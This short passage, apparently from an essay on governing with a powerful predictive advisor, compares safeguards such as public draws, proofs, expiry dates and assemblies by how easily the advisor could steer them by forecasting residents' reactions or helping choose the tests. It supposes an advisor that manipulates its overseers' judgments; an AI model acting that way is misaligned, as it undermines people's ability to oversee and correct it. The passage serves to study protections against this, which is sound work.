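Proofs and draws are the most reliable, because neither depends on how people react. If the clerk draws numbered balls in public, the advisor can know the odds but not the result. An expiry date still takes effect, but it protects the residents less if the advisor can predict that they will renew the rule. The menu and the assembly are the most vulnerable because, like the right to refuse a proposal, they depend on how people judge what they are shown.

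Even the draw is safe only if the advisor did not help choose the tests. The residents should therefore decide on the tests, the method of the draw and the expiry date before they ask for any proposal, and preferably before a dispute arises. They may choose worse tests than the advisor would have suggested, but if they ask it which safeguards to use, it can forecast the effects of those too.
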